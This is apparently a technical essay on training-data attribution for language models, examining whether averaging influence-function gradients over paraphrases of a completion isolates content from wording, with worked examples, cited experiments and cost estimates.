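Averaging over rewordings works only if their gradients have something in common. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth provide the closest evidence. They took 988 pairs of prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both parts of each pair. They then compared the gradient of each paraphrase with those of the original and four other pairs that shared words with the paraphrase. The original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity in 99.3 percent of cases, compared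 with 20 percent expected by chance.

In a second test, the model received the paraphrased prompt and wrote a new answer. The original pair ranked first only 21.8 percent of the time.

The first result shows that a faithful paraphrase has a gradient much more like the original's than like those of the other candidates. But what the two gradients have in common could come from shared words. For example, one paraphrase turned "Can brain cells move?" into "Are brain cells capable of moving?", which keeps the topic words. The other four candidates were probably about something else, since they came from a set of fewer than a thousand varied prompts. The test didn't include the difficult case for attribution, a text with the same phrasing and a different fact. It also only ranked the candidates, so it gives no value for $\rho$.

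The second test is not about rewordings, because the new answer may have different content. It is closer to ordinary attribution, though, since the query is a text that the model wrote. Part of the reason for the low accuracy may be mathematical. For completions sampled from the model itself, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

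When a model samples completions of the same prompt, their gradients cancel out on average, so much of any one completion's gradient may reflect the particular tokens sampled. Gradients of rewordings from another source don't cancel this way, so averaging them could give a steadier query gradient than the exact string does, although part of that average may just reflect the paraphraser's style.

The choice of layers also mattered. Hinterleitner and colleagues found a small set of the model's weight matrices that raised accuracy in the second test to about 36 percent. They chose the set by its accuracy on the same queries, so the figure is probably too high. The early and late layers did best and the middle layers worst, whereas Grosse and colleagues found their most abstract matches mainly in the middle layers. Finding an original is a different task from finding a text with the same theme,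 but computing gradients for only some layers may change how much phrasing counts.

### Averaging gradients over many prompts

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, averaged gradients for another purpose, to find which instructions affect a model similarly. For each instruction, such as "enthusiastic", they had the model generate a text for each of 100 prompts containing it. They then computed the gradient of each text's log-probability given the same prompt without the instruction, and averaged the 100 gradients. They counted two instructions as similar if their average gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 for Mistral 7B or 0.98 for Llama 3 8B.

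The averages predicted how the models behaved. Jones and colleagues looked for pairs of instructions that had similar averages although human annotators thought one shouldn't lead to the other. When they asked Llama 3 8B to follow one instruction from such a pair, GPT-4 judged that the unexpected effect appeared 79.7 percent of the time on average. For pairs chosen from the annotators' judgments alone, the figure was 48.1 percent. In one case, "enthusiastic" texts were judged more "dishonest" 97 percent of the time.

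So a signal shared by 100 texts on different topics can survive averaging. The texts in this experiment varied in topic but not in style, so averaging suppressed content and kept style. Averaging over rewordings uses the same mechanism to suppress phrasing and keep content.

Averaging could have produced these high cosines even if the individual gradients were not very similar. Suppose each gradient is a common vector of length 1 plus independent noise of squared length $s^2$. The cosine between two individual gradients is then about $1/(1+s^2)$, and between two averages of $n$ gradients it is about $1/(1+s^2/n)$. With $n = 100$, a cosine of 0.98 between averages is compatible with only 0.33 between individual gradients, and 0.93 is compatible with 0.12. Jones and colleagues also took gradients with respect to the embedding of one prompt token, not the model's parameters, so their numbers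 don't apply to influence scores.

### Averaging a model's internal representations

More direct evidence that averaging can separate meaning from grammar comes from hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it processes a text. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, translated about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words into six languages. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states of the six translations in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result a semantic centroid. They then removed the part of the English sentence's vector that lay along its centroid and tested what information was left.

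One test was whether a simple classifier could identify which of 96 grammatical patterns the sentence had. The other was whether the correct English paraphrase was among the three with the most similar vectors. For comparison, they also removed an average over sentences with the same grammar but different meanings.

| What they removed | Correct grammatical pattern | Paraphrase in the top three |
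|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Average over the sentence's translations | 85% | 66% |
| Average over another sentence's translations | 85% | 83% |
| Average over sentences with the same grammar | 10% | 90% |

Removing the average over translations eliminated a good deal of the meaning but did not affect the grammar test. Acevedo and colleagues had asked for sentences without proper nouns, so names that look alike in several languages can't explain much of this. In a related comparison, they found no significant change between using four languages and six. The variance formula predicts a drop of at most $\sigma^2/12$ for that change, so their result is consistent with almost any value of $\rho$.

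The separation was incomplete. The correct paraphrase was still in the top three for 66 percent of sentences, and the averages for grammar and meaning together accounted for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of the sentence vectors.

It is also uncertain whether gradients would behave like hidden states. For a weight matrix in the network, one token's contribution to the gradient is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ is the error signal that comes back from the output. The similarity of two such contributions is a product:

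$$\langle \delta a^\top, \delta' a'^\top \rangle = (\delta \cdot \delta')(a \cdot a')$$

Two rewordings may have similar hidden states but very different error signals, because their next tokens differ. A document's influence on them could then differ even though the model represents their meaning similarly.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, separate the directions in which a hidden state changes under paraphrase from those in which it changes with meaning. They report that changes of meaning lie largely outside the paraphrase directions. This suggests removing the paraphrase directions from a query gradient instead of averaging, but the evidence is again about hidden states rather than gradients.

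### Attribution with more than one query

*Concept Influence* criticizes exact-string attribution most directly, arguing that a single test example biases the results towards similar syntax and vocabulary. It instead measures a concept vector, which is a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait such as "evil".

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Half of each training set was harmless, and the other half contained conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. The experimenters ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on a trait, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had a language model grade the result for that trait. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, removing examples by the concept-vector ranking worked better on all four training sets than removing them by ordinary influence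 functions.

The influence-function baseline also pooled several queries, so this isn't proof that a single query is the problem. For both methods, the experimenters took responses from the fine-tuned model, ranked them by the trait and averaged the gradients of the top few, apparently five in the main comparison. The experiment therefore compared two measurement functions. Outside the medical data, the scores from the two methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45.

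Using five responses instead of one also made little difference to the results. This is mildly discouraging for averaging, but the five were different responses, not rewordings of one. The test was also coarse. A method only had to separate the good half of a training set from the bad half, so the top ten documents could have changed completely without much effect on the outcome.

In the example offered for the bias, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. For this one response, influence functions favoured groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept-vector method favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The distraction came at least partly from the side topics rather than the phrasing. Every faithful rewording would still mention those topics, so averaging over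 rewordings would not remove the distraction, though averaging over different pieces of violent advice might.

The advantage was also smaller on ordinary data. When the experimenters selected the safest examples from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people, the concept-vector method did slightly worse than influence functions for the smallest selections, though within the margin of error, and better once the selection exceeded 10 percent of the data. The best overall method was a much simpler one that computes no gradients. It is the first row in this table of the time needed to score 1,000 training examples:

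| Method | What it computes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Match between the example's hidden state and the concept vector | 57 |
| Projection difference | The same, minus the match for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Concept-vector influence | Influence on the concept vector's activation | 1,170 |
| Influence functions | Influence on the response's loss | 1,161 |

The times for the last two methods leave out the inverse Hessian. They are almost equal, as expected when only the measurement function changes.

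*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* pooled far more queries. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, it averaged over 307 to 462 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with each pair illustrating the same rule in different words from the other pairs. The researchers ranked by influence the Wikipedia sentences used to train five small models of about 67 million parameters. They excluded sentences that directly showed the rule and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. By BM25 score, these were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries as random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

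Retraining without these sentences also lowered the models' accuracy on new sentence pairs by 3 to 44 percentage points more than retraining without the random sentences (median about 12). This is good evidence that a pooled measurement can find influential documents that share few words with the queries. Pooling may not fully explain this result, though. Each pair contrasted two nearly identical sentences, which cancels much of their shared wording. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also excluded from this group the sentences that directly showed the rule, which were closer to the queries in vocabulary for 14 of the 15 phenomena. Ranking documents using one pair at a time, with everything else unchanged, would show how much pooling contributed.

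## Bias toward the wording the paraphraser favours

More rewordings from the same paraphraser make the averaged score more precise, but they don't make it independent of wording. As their number $K$ grows, the score settles on an average over that paraphraser's rewording distribution:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{I}_k(z) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{r\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{I}_r(z)\big]$$

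Suppose a paraphraser writes "commence" for "begin" in 80 percent of its rewordings, and a document raises the log-probability of every rewording that contains "commence" by 0.10. This preference adds 0.08 to the document's score on average. The standard error of that contribution is about 0.013 with ten rewordings and 0.0013 with a thousand, so using more rewordings makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. A paraphraser that chose "commence" 10 percent of the time would have added 0.01. Such preferences are one reason to expect a positive correlation $\rho$ in the variance formula.

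### Where the paraphraser enters the score

Let $C$ be the set of all texts that express the content of the completion, and $P(C \mid x; \theta)$ the probability that the model's reply to the prompt is one of them. The probability of a single rewording is this number times the probability of that wording among all the texts in $C$. If every rewording really does express the content, taking logarithms and averaging over $Q$ gives

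$$f_Q(\theta) = \log P(C \mid x; \theta) - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, p_C(\theta)\big) - H(Q)$$

Here $p_C$ is the model's own distribution over wordings of the content. The KL divergence measures how far $p_C$ is from the paraphraser's distribution and is zero only when the two are identical. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the rewordings are. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it contributes nothing to any influence score.

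A document can therefore get a high averaged score by making the model more likely to express the content, or by making the model's wording of it closer to the paraphraser's. The KL term disappears from the score if $Q$ equals $p_C$, because the divergence is then at its minimum and a small change in the parameters barely changes it. $Q$ equals $p_C$ when the rewordings are the model's own answers to the same prompt, sorted by content. Any other paraphraser adds some bias.

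### Habits, fixed words and topic

If the completion is "Cats shouldn't eat onions because onions damage their red blood cells," the score averaged over paraphrases still depends on three things besides the claim itself.

| What remains | Example | Does a different paraphraser remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The paraphraser's habits | "the ingestion of", "results in" | Yes, if it has other habits |
| Words with no good substitute | "cats", "onions" | No |
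| The topic | "Onions do cats no harm" has the same topic | No |

The KL term reflects wording habits, while $P(C \mid x)$ reflects the fixed words and the topic, since the model can't express this claim without mentioning cats and onions. The same applies to names, numbers and technical terms. A document that only makes the model more likely to talk about cats and onions raises the probability of both the claim and its opposite.

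Experiments on shared words suggest that this is a practical problem. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared each text with a paraphrase and with a distractor, which shared most of the text's words but had a different meaning. They counted a success when the text and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred throughout the models' layers, but less often in the later ones. When the researchers edited a fact in a model's weights, its predictions also shifted for distractors that shared words with the edited text. This editing result is closer to attribution, because an influence score also estimates the effect of a small change in the weights.

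### How a formal paraphraser changes a ranking

Three invented documents show how the paraphraser's habits can change a ranking. The first is a forum post that says "don't let your cat near onions, they wreck its red blood cells". The second is an encyclopedia article that makes the same claim, and the third is an encyclopedia article on lead poisoning in humans.

A formal paraphraser produces rewordings like "The ingestion of onions by cats results in damage to the red blood cells." Each contains three phrases typical of encyclopedias, and both articles raise the log-probability of each phrase by 0.04. A casual paraphraser's rewordings each contain three phrases typical of forums, and the forum post raises the log-probability of each of those phrases by 0.04. The two documents about onions also raise the log-probability of every rewording by 0.10 because of what they say.

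| Document | Formal paraphraser | Casual paraphraser | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on onions | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Encyclopedia article on onions | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Encyclopedia article on lead | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

With the formal paraphraser, the article on lead ranks above a forum post that states the exact claim. The median doesn't reveal the problem here, because the article scores 0.12 on every formal rewording. The effect could also be larger than in the table, because formal phrases are improbable as a reply to a casual question and improbable tokens tend to have large gradients.

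As with the apologetic refusals, the formal ranking is correct for this formally worded claim and is wrong only if someone reads it as a ranking by content.

### When the model rewords its own output

Asking the model under study for rewordings is convenient, but $Q$ will usually differ from $p_C$, because an instruction to reword a text is a different prompt from the user's question. A model that answers casually may still write "the ingestion of onions" when asked to rephrase the answer.

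If the model learned that phrase from encyclopedia articles, those articles led it to choose the phrase when paraphrasing, and they also raise the phrase's log-probability. This makes the measurement circular, because the articles score highly on paraphrases they influenced. Paraphrasing with another model trained on the same web pages doesn't solve this, because that model probably learned the phrase from the same articles.

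Memorisation can cause the same problem more directly. A model might "reword" the sentence about cats by reproducing a sentence from a particular article, which would then get credit for its own wording. Checking for long runs of words shared between the rewordings and the top-ranked documents should catch this.

When the model that generated the text also paraphrases it, the bias is harder to recognise, because the favoured documents are in the training set and the model did learn those phrases from them. The bias isn't necessarily larger, because the model's paraphrases may well be closer to its usual wording than another model's would be, which makes the KL term smaller.

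### How much style survives paraphrasing

Rewordings can keep traces of the text they came from. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to identify which of eight models had written a reply. Its accuracy was 81.4 percent on the original replies and 71.9 percent after GPT-4o-mini had completely rewritten them, while chance was 12.5 percent. Removing formatting, capitals, punctuation and the words at either end of each rewritten reply lowered accuracy to 55.9 percent.

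This doesn't mean that most of the phrasing survived, because models also differ in what they say, which a faithful rewording has to keep, and GPT-4o-mini was told to preserve the tone, formality and paragraph order. But a classifier that used only short runs of words and characters was still right 68.2 percent of the time on the rewritten replies. Some of the completion's own wording may therefore remain in the average even if the completion isn't on the list.

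Modarres and colleagues used only one paraphraser in that test, so it can't show how recognisable a paraphraser's own style is. Their results on rewriting are more relevant. Forty of their prompts supplied a passage and asked the model to rewrite it, and the classifier identified the right model for 35.9 percent of these replies, compared with 87.8 percent for creative writing. A model has less freedom when it rewrites, so its habits show less, but 35.9 percent is still almost three times chance. The figure may also understate how recognisable rewrites are, because the classifier was trained on other kinds of prompts.

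Even a weak habit in the paraphraser's wording can affect attribution, because averaging keeps whatever recurs. A habit that is hard to spot in one rewording may be a large part of the style that remains after averaging fifty.

The paraphraser's wording also changes how likely a text is, by an amount that differs between models. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method for detecting whether a model trained on a text. Before publication, Llama 3.1 405B writes ten paraphrases of the text, and the owner publishes one of them. The owner later scores the original and the published version with the suspect model and with a reference model that has not trained on the text. The score is a normalised log-probability over each text's least expected tokens. If the ratio of the two scores differs enough between the models, the owner concludes that the suspect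 model trained on the published version.

When the owner picked paraphrases at random, the test gave a false alarm for Wikipedia text that the suspect model had never seen (p = 0.00002, against a threshold of 0.0001), but not for the other three collections. So paraphrasing alone can change relative likelihood differently in two models, which here came from the same family. Influence scores ignore constant shifts, but this result suggests that a paraphraser whose wording suits one model may not suit another.

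SPECTRA avoids the false alarm by favouring paraphrases whose score is close to the original's. An attribution study could use the same rule, but the rule matches only the score, and two paraphrases with the same score can have very different vocabulary.

Shetty and colleagues also have some evidence on casual text. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the published paraphrases scored 0.93 for Wikipedia and 0.76 for Hacker News, a technology forum. The lower score is close to the average of 0.78 for human paraphrases. But human raters were less satisfied with how the paraphrases kept the structure of the originals, which the paraphraser sometimes lost in conversational text. I would therefore check the rewordings of forum-style completions most carefully.

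### What counts as a change of wording

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, studied a related question in hidden states. They searched for directions that respond to changes of meaning but not to rewording. Their data had eight kinds of rewording, and they repeatedly left two kinds out of the search, then tested the directions on those two. The table gives the directions' selectivity on the kinds left out as a fraction of their selectivity on the kinds included. The ranges cover seven models and two versions of the method.

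| Kinds of rewording left out | Selectivity retained |
|---|---|
| Questions and passives | 1.06–1.43 |
| Casual and technical style | 0.81–0.93 |
| Simplified and verbose versions | 0.60–0.69 |

The directions worked at least as well on new grammatical forms as on familiar kinds of rewording, but worse on simpler or longer versions. The fractions are rough, because some kinds of rewording are harder than others even when the search includes them. Still, they are a reason to ask for simple and verbose rewordings explicitly instead of relying on passives and formal versions to cover them.

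They also changed the model that wrote the data. Directions learned from Mistral's texts were 1.09 to 1.75 times as selective on Qwen's texts as on Mistral's, while directions learned from Qwen's texts were only 0.31 to 0.71 times as selective on Mistral's texts as on Qwen's. This fall probably reflects how easy Qwen's texts were to begin with, more than a strong dependence on the paraphraser, because in all 14 comparisons the directions learned from Qwen's texts were more selective on Mistral's texts than the directions learned from Mistral's texts were. None of these figures measures gradients or influence scores.

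### Other paraphrasers, weights and languages

The most obvious remedy is to combine several dissimilar paraphrasers. If four paraphrasers get equal weight, a habit unique to one has a quarter of the effect it would have alone, but a habit shared by all four keeps its full effect. In the onion example, mixing a formal and a casual paraphraser was enough to rank the article on lead last.

Different language models may paraphrase in similar ways. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had each model paraphrase a text and then its own output, for 15 rounds. The versions soon settled into two alternating forms. One text about the filibuster in the US Senate went from "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and back again. The researchers measured the alternation as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two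 rounds before, so 1 means perfect alternation. For English sentences, the value was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B.

The cycle persisted despite switching between four models from round to round, changing the prompt at random, or raising the temperature. Using a longer prompt to request more varied grammar and syntax lowered the value from 0.80 to 0.67 on paragraphs. Wang and colleagues conclude that different models tend towards similar wordings.

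The experiment reworded each rewording in turn, however, whereas attribution needs separate rewordings of one original. It also kept the most probable of ten candidates in every round, which favoured convergence. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to reword a rewording, but only a moderate reason to doubt that several models will give a varied set. Adding rewordings from people or grammar rules is safer than adding a fourth chat model.

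Another remedy is to keep the paraphraser but weight each rewording by $R(r)/Q(r)$, where $R$ is a chosen reference distribution, such as the way people write on forums. The weighted average converges to the average under $R$ as the number of rewordings grows, provided the paraphraser can produce every wording that $R$ includes. But the ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences at each token compound. If each of 20 independent tokens contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logarithm of the ratio, that logarithm has a variance of 5. If it is also roughly normal, the effective sample size is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent, of the number of rewordings, which is about seven for a thousand rewordings.

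Weighting by broad type is more practical. If 18 of 20 rewordings are formal and the reference is half formal and half casual, the two casual ones get a quarter of the weight each. The weighted average is then about as precise as an unweighted average of seven rewordings, and half of the result depends on two texts. The weighting corrects only the features that someone has labelled, and it can't supply a wording that the paraphraser never uses. It does make the choice of reference public.

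Translation removes the English habits, but translators have their own, and translated text often keeps some of the source language's word order and idiom. Round-trip translation doesn't avoid the problem either. When Wang and colleagues had a model repeatedly translate paragraphs back and forth, the alternation was stronger than for paraphrasing, at 0.87 against 0.80.

### Subtracting a contrary statement

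None of these remedies removes the topic. To do that, one can have the same paraphraser reword a contrary statement $\bar{y}$, such as "Onions do cats no harm", and subtract its average:

$$\Delta f = \mathbb{E}_{r\sim Q_y}\big[\log p(r \mid x;\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q_{\bar y}}\big[\log p(s \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

This is the influence contrast of Sindlinger and colleagues with an average on each side. Write $\bar{C}$ for the set of texts that express the contrary statement. Applying the earlier decomposition to both averages gives

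$$\Delta f = \log\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(\bar{C} \mid x)} - \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_y \,\|\, p_C\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q_{\bar y} \,\|\, p_{\bar C}\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

Let $T$ be the set of all texts on the topic, whatever claims they contain. Since $P(C \mid x) = P(T \mid x)\,P(C \mid T, x)$, and the same holds for $\bar{C}$, the factor $P(T \mid x)$ cancels from the ratio. A document that only makes the model more likely to discuss onions and cats gets no credit from this term. Fixed words that occur in both statements cancel in much the same way.

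The effect of style cancels if a document changes both divergences by the same amount. This requires the paraphraser to use the same habitual phrases at the same rates for both statements, and the model to respond to those phrases in the same way. The formal paraphraser in the table below meets these conditions. Of the 0.10 that the two documents about onions scored for content, 0.04 comes from the topic, which is the only part of that content shared by a children's story about a cat and an onion.

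| Document | Claim | Contrary statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on onions | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Encyclopedia article on onions | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Encyclopedia article on lead | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Story about a cat and an onion | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The subtraction works perfectly here only because of the numbers in this example. A language model may reword a false medical claim differently from a true one, for instance by adding a warning, attributing the claim to someone else, or writing shorter sentences. If the contrary rewordings contained only one encyclopedic phrase instead of three, the article on lead would score 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, which would put it back above the forum post.

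One way to avoid this bias is to reword only the claim, then make the smallest edit that turns each rewording into its contrary. For example, "The ingestion of onions by cats results in damage to the red blood cells" becomes "The ingestion of onions by cats results in no damage to the red blood cells." Both sentences in each pair then contain the same phrases the paraphraser habitually uses, although the model may still respond to those phrases a little differently after the edit.

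Even with matched pairs, the contrary statement adds its own words. A document that makes "no damage" or "harmless" less likely rises in the ranking, whether or not it mentions cats. For the first US president, the contrary could be a negation or a sentence that names John Adams, but the second option lowers the ranking of documents about Adams. Ahtesham and Zhong's directions separated negation from rewording well, with a selectivity of 1.69 to 4.82 in four models, but their selectivity was only 0.49 to 0.58 for swapped names and other entities. If gradients behave similarly, a swapped name could be hard to tell apart from a change of wording. That favours negation, although it adds the word "not". For a paragraph of advice with six claims, it isn't clear what the contrary would be.

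For well-known facts, the score mostly measures how documents affect rewordings of the contrary, which the model would hardly ever state. Suppose the claim and its contrary are the only options within the topic, and the model gives the claim a share $P = 0.99$. If a document raises $P$ by a small amount $\delta$, the log-probability of the claim rises by about $\delta/0.99$ and that of the contrary falls by about $\delta/0.01$. The contrary therefore supplies 99 percent of the change in the difference between them.

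The subtraction also discards information about which documents taught the model the topic. An investigator may want that information to explain why the model brought up onions at all.

### Testing for the bias

Nobody seems to have measured how much influence rankings depend on the paraphraser, but the test is simple to describe:

1. Collect, say, 40 rewordings of the completion from each of two paraphrasers, A and B.
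2. Split each set at random into halves of 20. Versions from a single reply stay in the same half.
3. Score all the documents on each half.
4. Correlate the scores from the two halves of A, and do the same for B. This shows how much the scores vary by chance.
5. Correlate the scores from a half of A with those from a half of B.
6. Repeat with new random splits and average the correlations.

If A and B have no effect of their own, the correlation between paraphrasers should match the correlations within them. The size of any gap has a useful interpretation. Suppose a document's score is the sum of a part common to both paraphrasers, a part specific to one, and random error, all uncorrelated across documents. Then

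$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

estimates the share of the repeatable variance that both paraphrasers have in common, if the specific parts are about equally large. With correlations of 0.90 within each paraphraser and 0.63 between them, the ratio is 0.70. About 30 percent of what looks like a stable ranking would then come from the choice of paraphraser. Collecting more rewordings raises all three correlations but leaves the ratio where it is.

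Correlations over a whole training set can stay high even when the top-ranked documents change, so the test should also compare the top ten documents, both within and between paraphrasers. Labelling the style of the documents whose ranks change would show whether a formal paraphraser favours encyclopedias. A preliminary check that takes less compute is to train a classifier to tell A's rewordings from B's. If it does so easily, the paraphrasers' styles differ, but they may still produce similar rankings.

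The test can't detect habits that A and B share, and it doesn't measure the effect of fixed words or topic. Measuring that effect requires documents that match in everything except the fact. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a suitable collection in *DataDignity* to test methods for finding the document that supports an answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, along with "anti-documents" that keep an article's topic, name, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. They then trained nine models further on the collection. The strongest text-search method put a supporting document in its top ten for 37.3 percent of answers, on average. A ranker trained on examples that included anti-documents reached 52.2 percent, though it also used other information, such as the models'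 hidden states.

The same collection could test averaged influence scores. If an anti-document ranks as high as the original article, the score mostly reflects topic, names and style. The rank could still measure influence correctly, because the model may have learned the name from the anti-document.

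## The added computational cost

With influence functions, averaging over 50 rewordings takes only slightly more computation than using one exact string, because nearly all of the computation is on the training documents.

### Counting the work in stages

Someone first has to fit the approximate Hessian. This is expensive, but one fit serves every query on the same model. Each query then goes through four stages:

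1. The paraphraser writes the rewordings and the filters reject the bad ones.
2. The model computes a query gradient for each rewording.
3. The attribution program multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian.
4. The program computes the gradient of each of the $N$ training documents and takes its dot product with the result of stage 3.

Influence scores are linear in the query gradient, so the program can average the $K$ gradients right after stage 2 and run stages 3 and 4 once, as it would for a single string. Apart from the paraphrasing, the extra computation is $K-1$ query gradients.

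Suppose there are 50 rewordings of 100 tokens each, including the prompt, and 10 million training documents of 500 tokens each. Stage 4 then computes gradients for 5 billion tokens. Stage 2 computes them for 5,000 tokens instead of 100, which adds about 0.0001 percent to the total.

Writing the rewordings also takes little compute. If half the candidates fail the filters, the paraphraser has to write 100, which is fewer than 10,000 tokens. Human review may well add the most time, since reading 100 candidates at a minute each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

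*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library with a setting that averages the gradients of several generations into one query. The paper's example configuration also scales gradients to unit length. Anyone who uses both settings should check which the library applies first, because the order can change the ranking.

### Averaging before or after scoring

The alternative is to keep a separate score for every rewording and average the scores at the end. The ranking is the same, but the work is different:

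| Work | Exact string | 50 rewordings, gradients averaged first | 50 rewordings, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query gradients | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Inverse-Hessian products | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Training gradients | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million, if all the queries fit in memory |
| Dot products | 10 million | 10 million | 500 million |
| Stored scores, at 4 bytes each | 40 MB | 40 MB | 2 GB |

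The compute needed for the 50 inverse-Hessian products depends on the method. With EK-FAC, each product takes an amount of compute comparable to an ordinary gradient computation. Iterative methods such as LiSSA often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. At 1,000 steps per product, the 50 products would require at least as much compute as 50,000 gradients, which is only 0.5 percent of the work on 10 million documents of similar length.

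Scoring each rewording separately shows how much a document's influence varies between rewordings. A document with a mean score of 0.05 over 50 rewordings might score 0.05 on every one, or 2.5 on one and zero on the other 49. In the second case, the standard error is also 0.05, as large as the mean. Averaging the gradients before scoring gives 0.05 in both cases, so they can't be told apart.

Running the averaged search first, then scoring only the top 1,000 documents on each rewording separately, gives most of this information with less computation. It takes 1,000 more training gradients, or 0.01 percent of the full search. It gives error bars for the documents that someone will read and identifies those that rank highly because of one rewording. It misses any document that scores well on 49 rewordings but so negatively on the last that its low mean keeps it out of the top 1,000.

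### Query batching

The table's third column applies only if all 50 query gradients are in memory while the program goes through the training documents. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 32 GB at 4 bytes per number, so 50 would take 1.6 TB. If only one fits at a time, the program has to compute every training gradient 50 times, for a total of 500 million gradient computations.

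Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, and Grosse and colleagues would have had to repeat it for each of their unrelated queries if the queries hadn't shared the gradients. Saving the full gradients to disk wouldn't have helped, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the queries by replacing each one's gradient matrices with rank-32 approximations after the inverse-Hessian step. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, this reduces the numbers stored from 67 million to about 655,000, so fifty compressed gradients take about half the space of one full gradient. They could therefore keep hundreds of queries in memory and score each training gradient against all of them before discarding it. The compression caused negligible error on their 52-billion-parameter model.

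Batching the rewordings produces all 50 separate scores in one pass over the training data, but it still requires extra inverse-Hessian products, comparisons and storage.

An averaged gradient may not compress as well as the gradient of a single completion. Before the inverse-Hessian step, the rank of a gradient matrix can't exceed the number of tokens in the query. That limit is 20 for a 20-token completion but 1,000 for the average of 50 rewordings of that length, so a rank-32 approximation could lose more of the averaged gradient. One averaged query needs no compression, but anyone batching averaged queries for many completions should check the approximation error first.

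### Other estimators

The extra cost is tiny in this example because the training gradients take so much work. Other estimators divide the work differently:

| Estimator | Exact string | 50 rewordings, one averaged score | 50 rewordings, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed index of training gradients | 1 query gradient, 1 search | 50 query gradients, 1 search | 50 query gradients, 50 searches |
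| Retraining on different subsets | 1 text evaluated per model | 50 texts per model | 50 texts per model |
| Differentiating through training | 3–5 times the cost of training | About the same | 150–250 times the cost of training |
| Gradient steps on the output | 20 gradients, 20 million training losses | 1,000 gradients, 20 million training losses | 1,000 gradients, 1 billion training losses |

In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) project each training gradient down to a few thousand numbers and save it to disk, so that later queries can reuse it. Computing the gradients takes about as much work as one pass of training, which they say often costs more than $1 million for pretraining data. TrackStar also stores projected gradients, with 65,536 numbers for each training example.

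With an index, computing the query gradients becomes a large share of the remaining work. A gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one 100-token rewording takes 4.8 trillion operations, and comparing its gradient with 10 million stored gradients of TrackStar's size takes another 1.3 trillion. Fifty rewordings therefore need about 40 times as much arithmetic as one string, even if their gradients are averaged before scoring. Scoring each rewording separately adds only another quarter to that, so there is little reason to average first.

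The added computation is still small in absolute terms. Computing gradients for 5,000 tokens takes no more work than for ten 500-token training documents, and reading the index (1.3 TB at 2 bytes per number) will probably take longer. An investigator with an index can also add rewordings later, but without one this requires another pass through the training data, so it is better to settle the list first.

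TrackStar corrects for shared templates by shrinking the directions that the query gradients have in common. If all the queries are rewordings of one completion, these directions include the content that averaging is supposed to keep. The investigator should therefore compute the correction from other queries or leave it out.

Some estimators retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data and record how the measurement changes. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes simulators among these methods. Simulators fit a simpler model to predict the results of training. Retraining methods need no query gradients, but they must evaluate $K$ strings on every retrained model. This takes little computation compared with the training. For a fine-tuning set of 2,048 examples with 512 tokens each, evaluating 50 rewordings of 100 tokens adds about 0.2 percent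 to the computation for a single pass over the data. Keeping a separate score for each rewording requires no extra evaluations, since each model already evaluates every rewording. The main precaution is to write the rewordings before deleting the retrained models.

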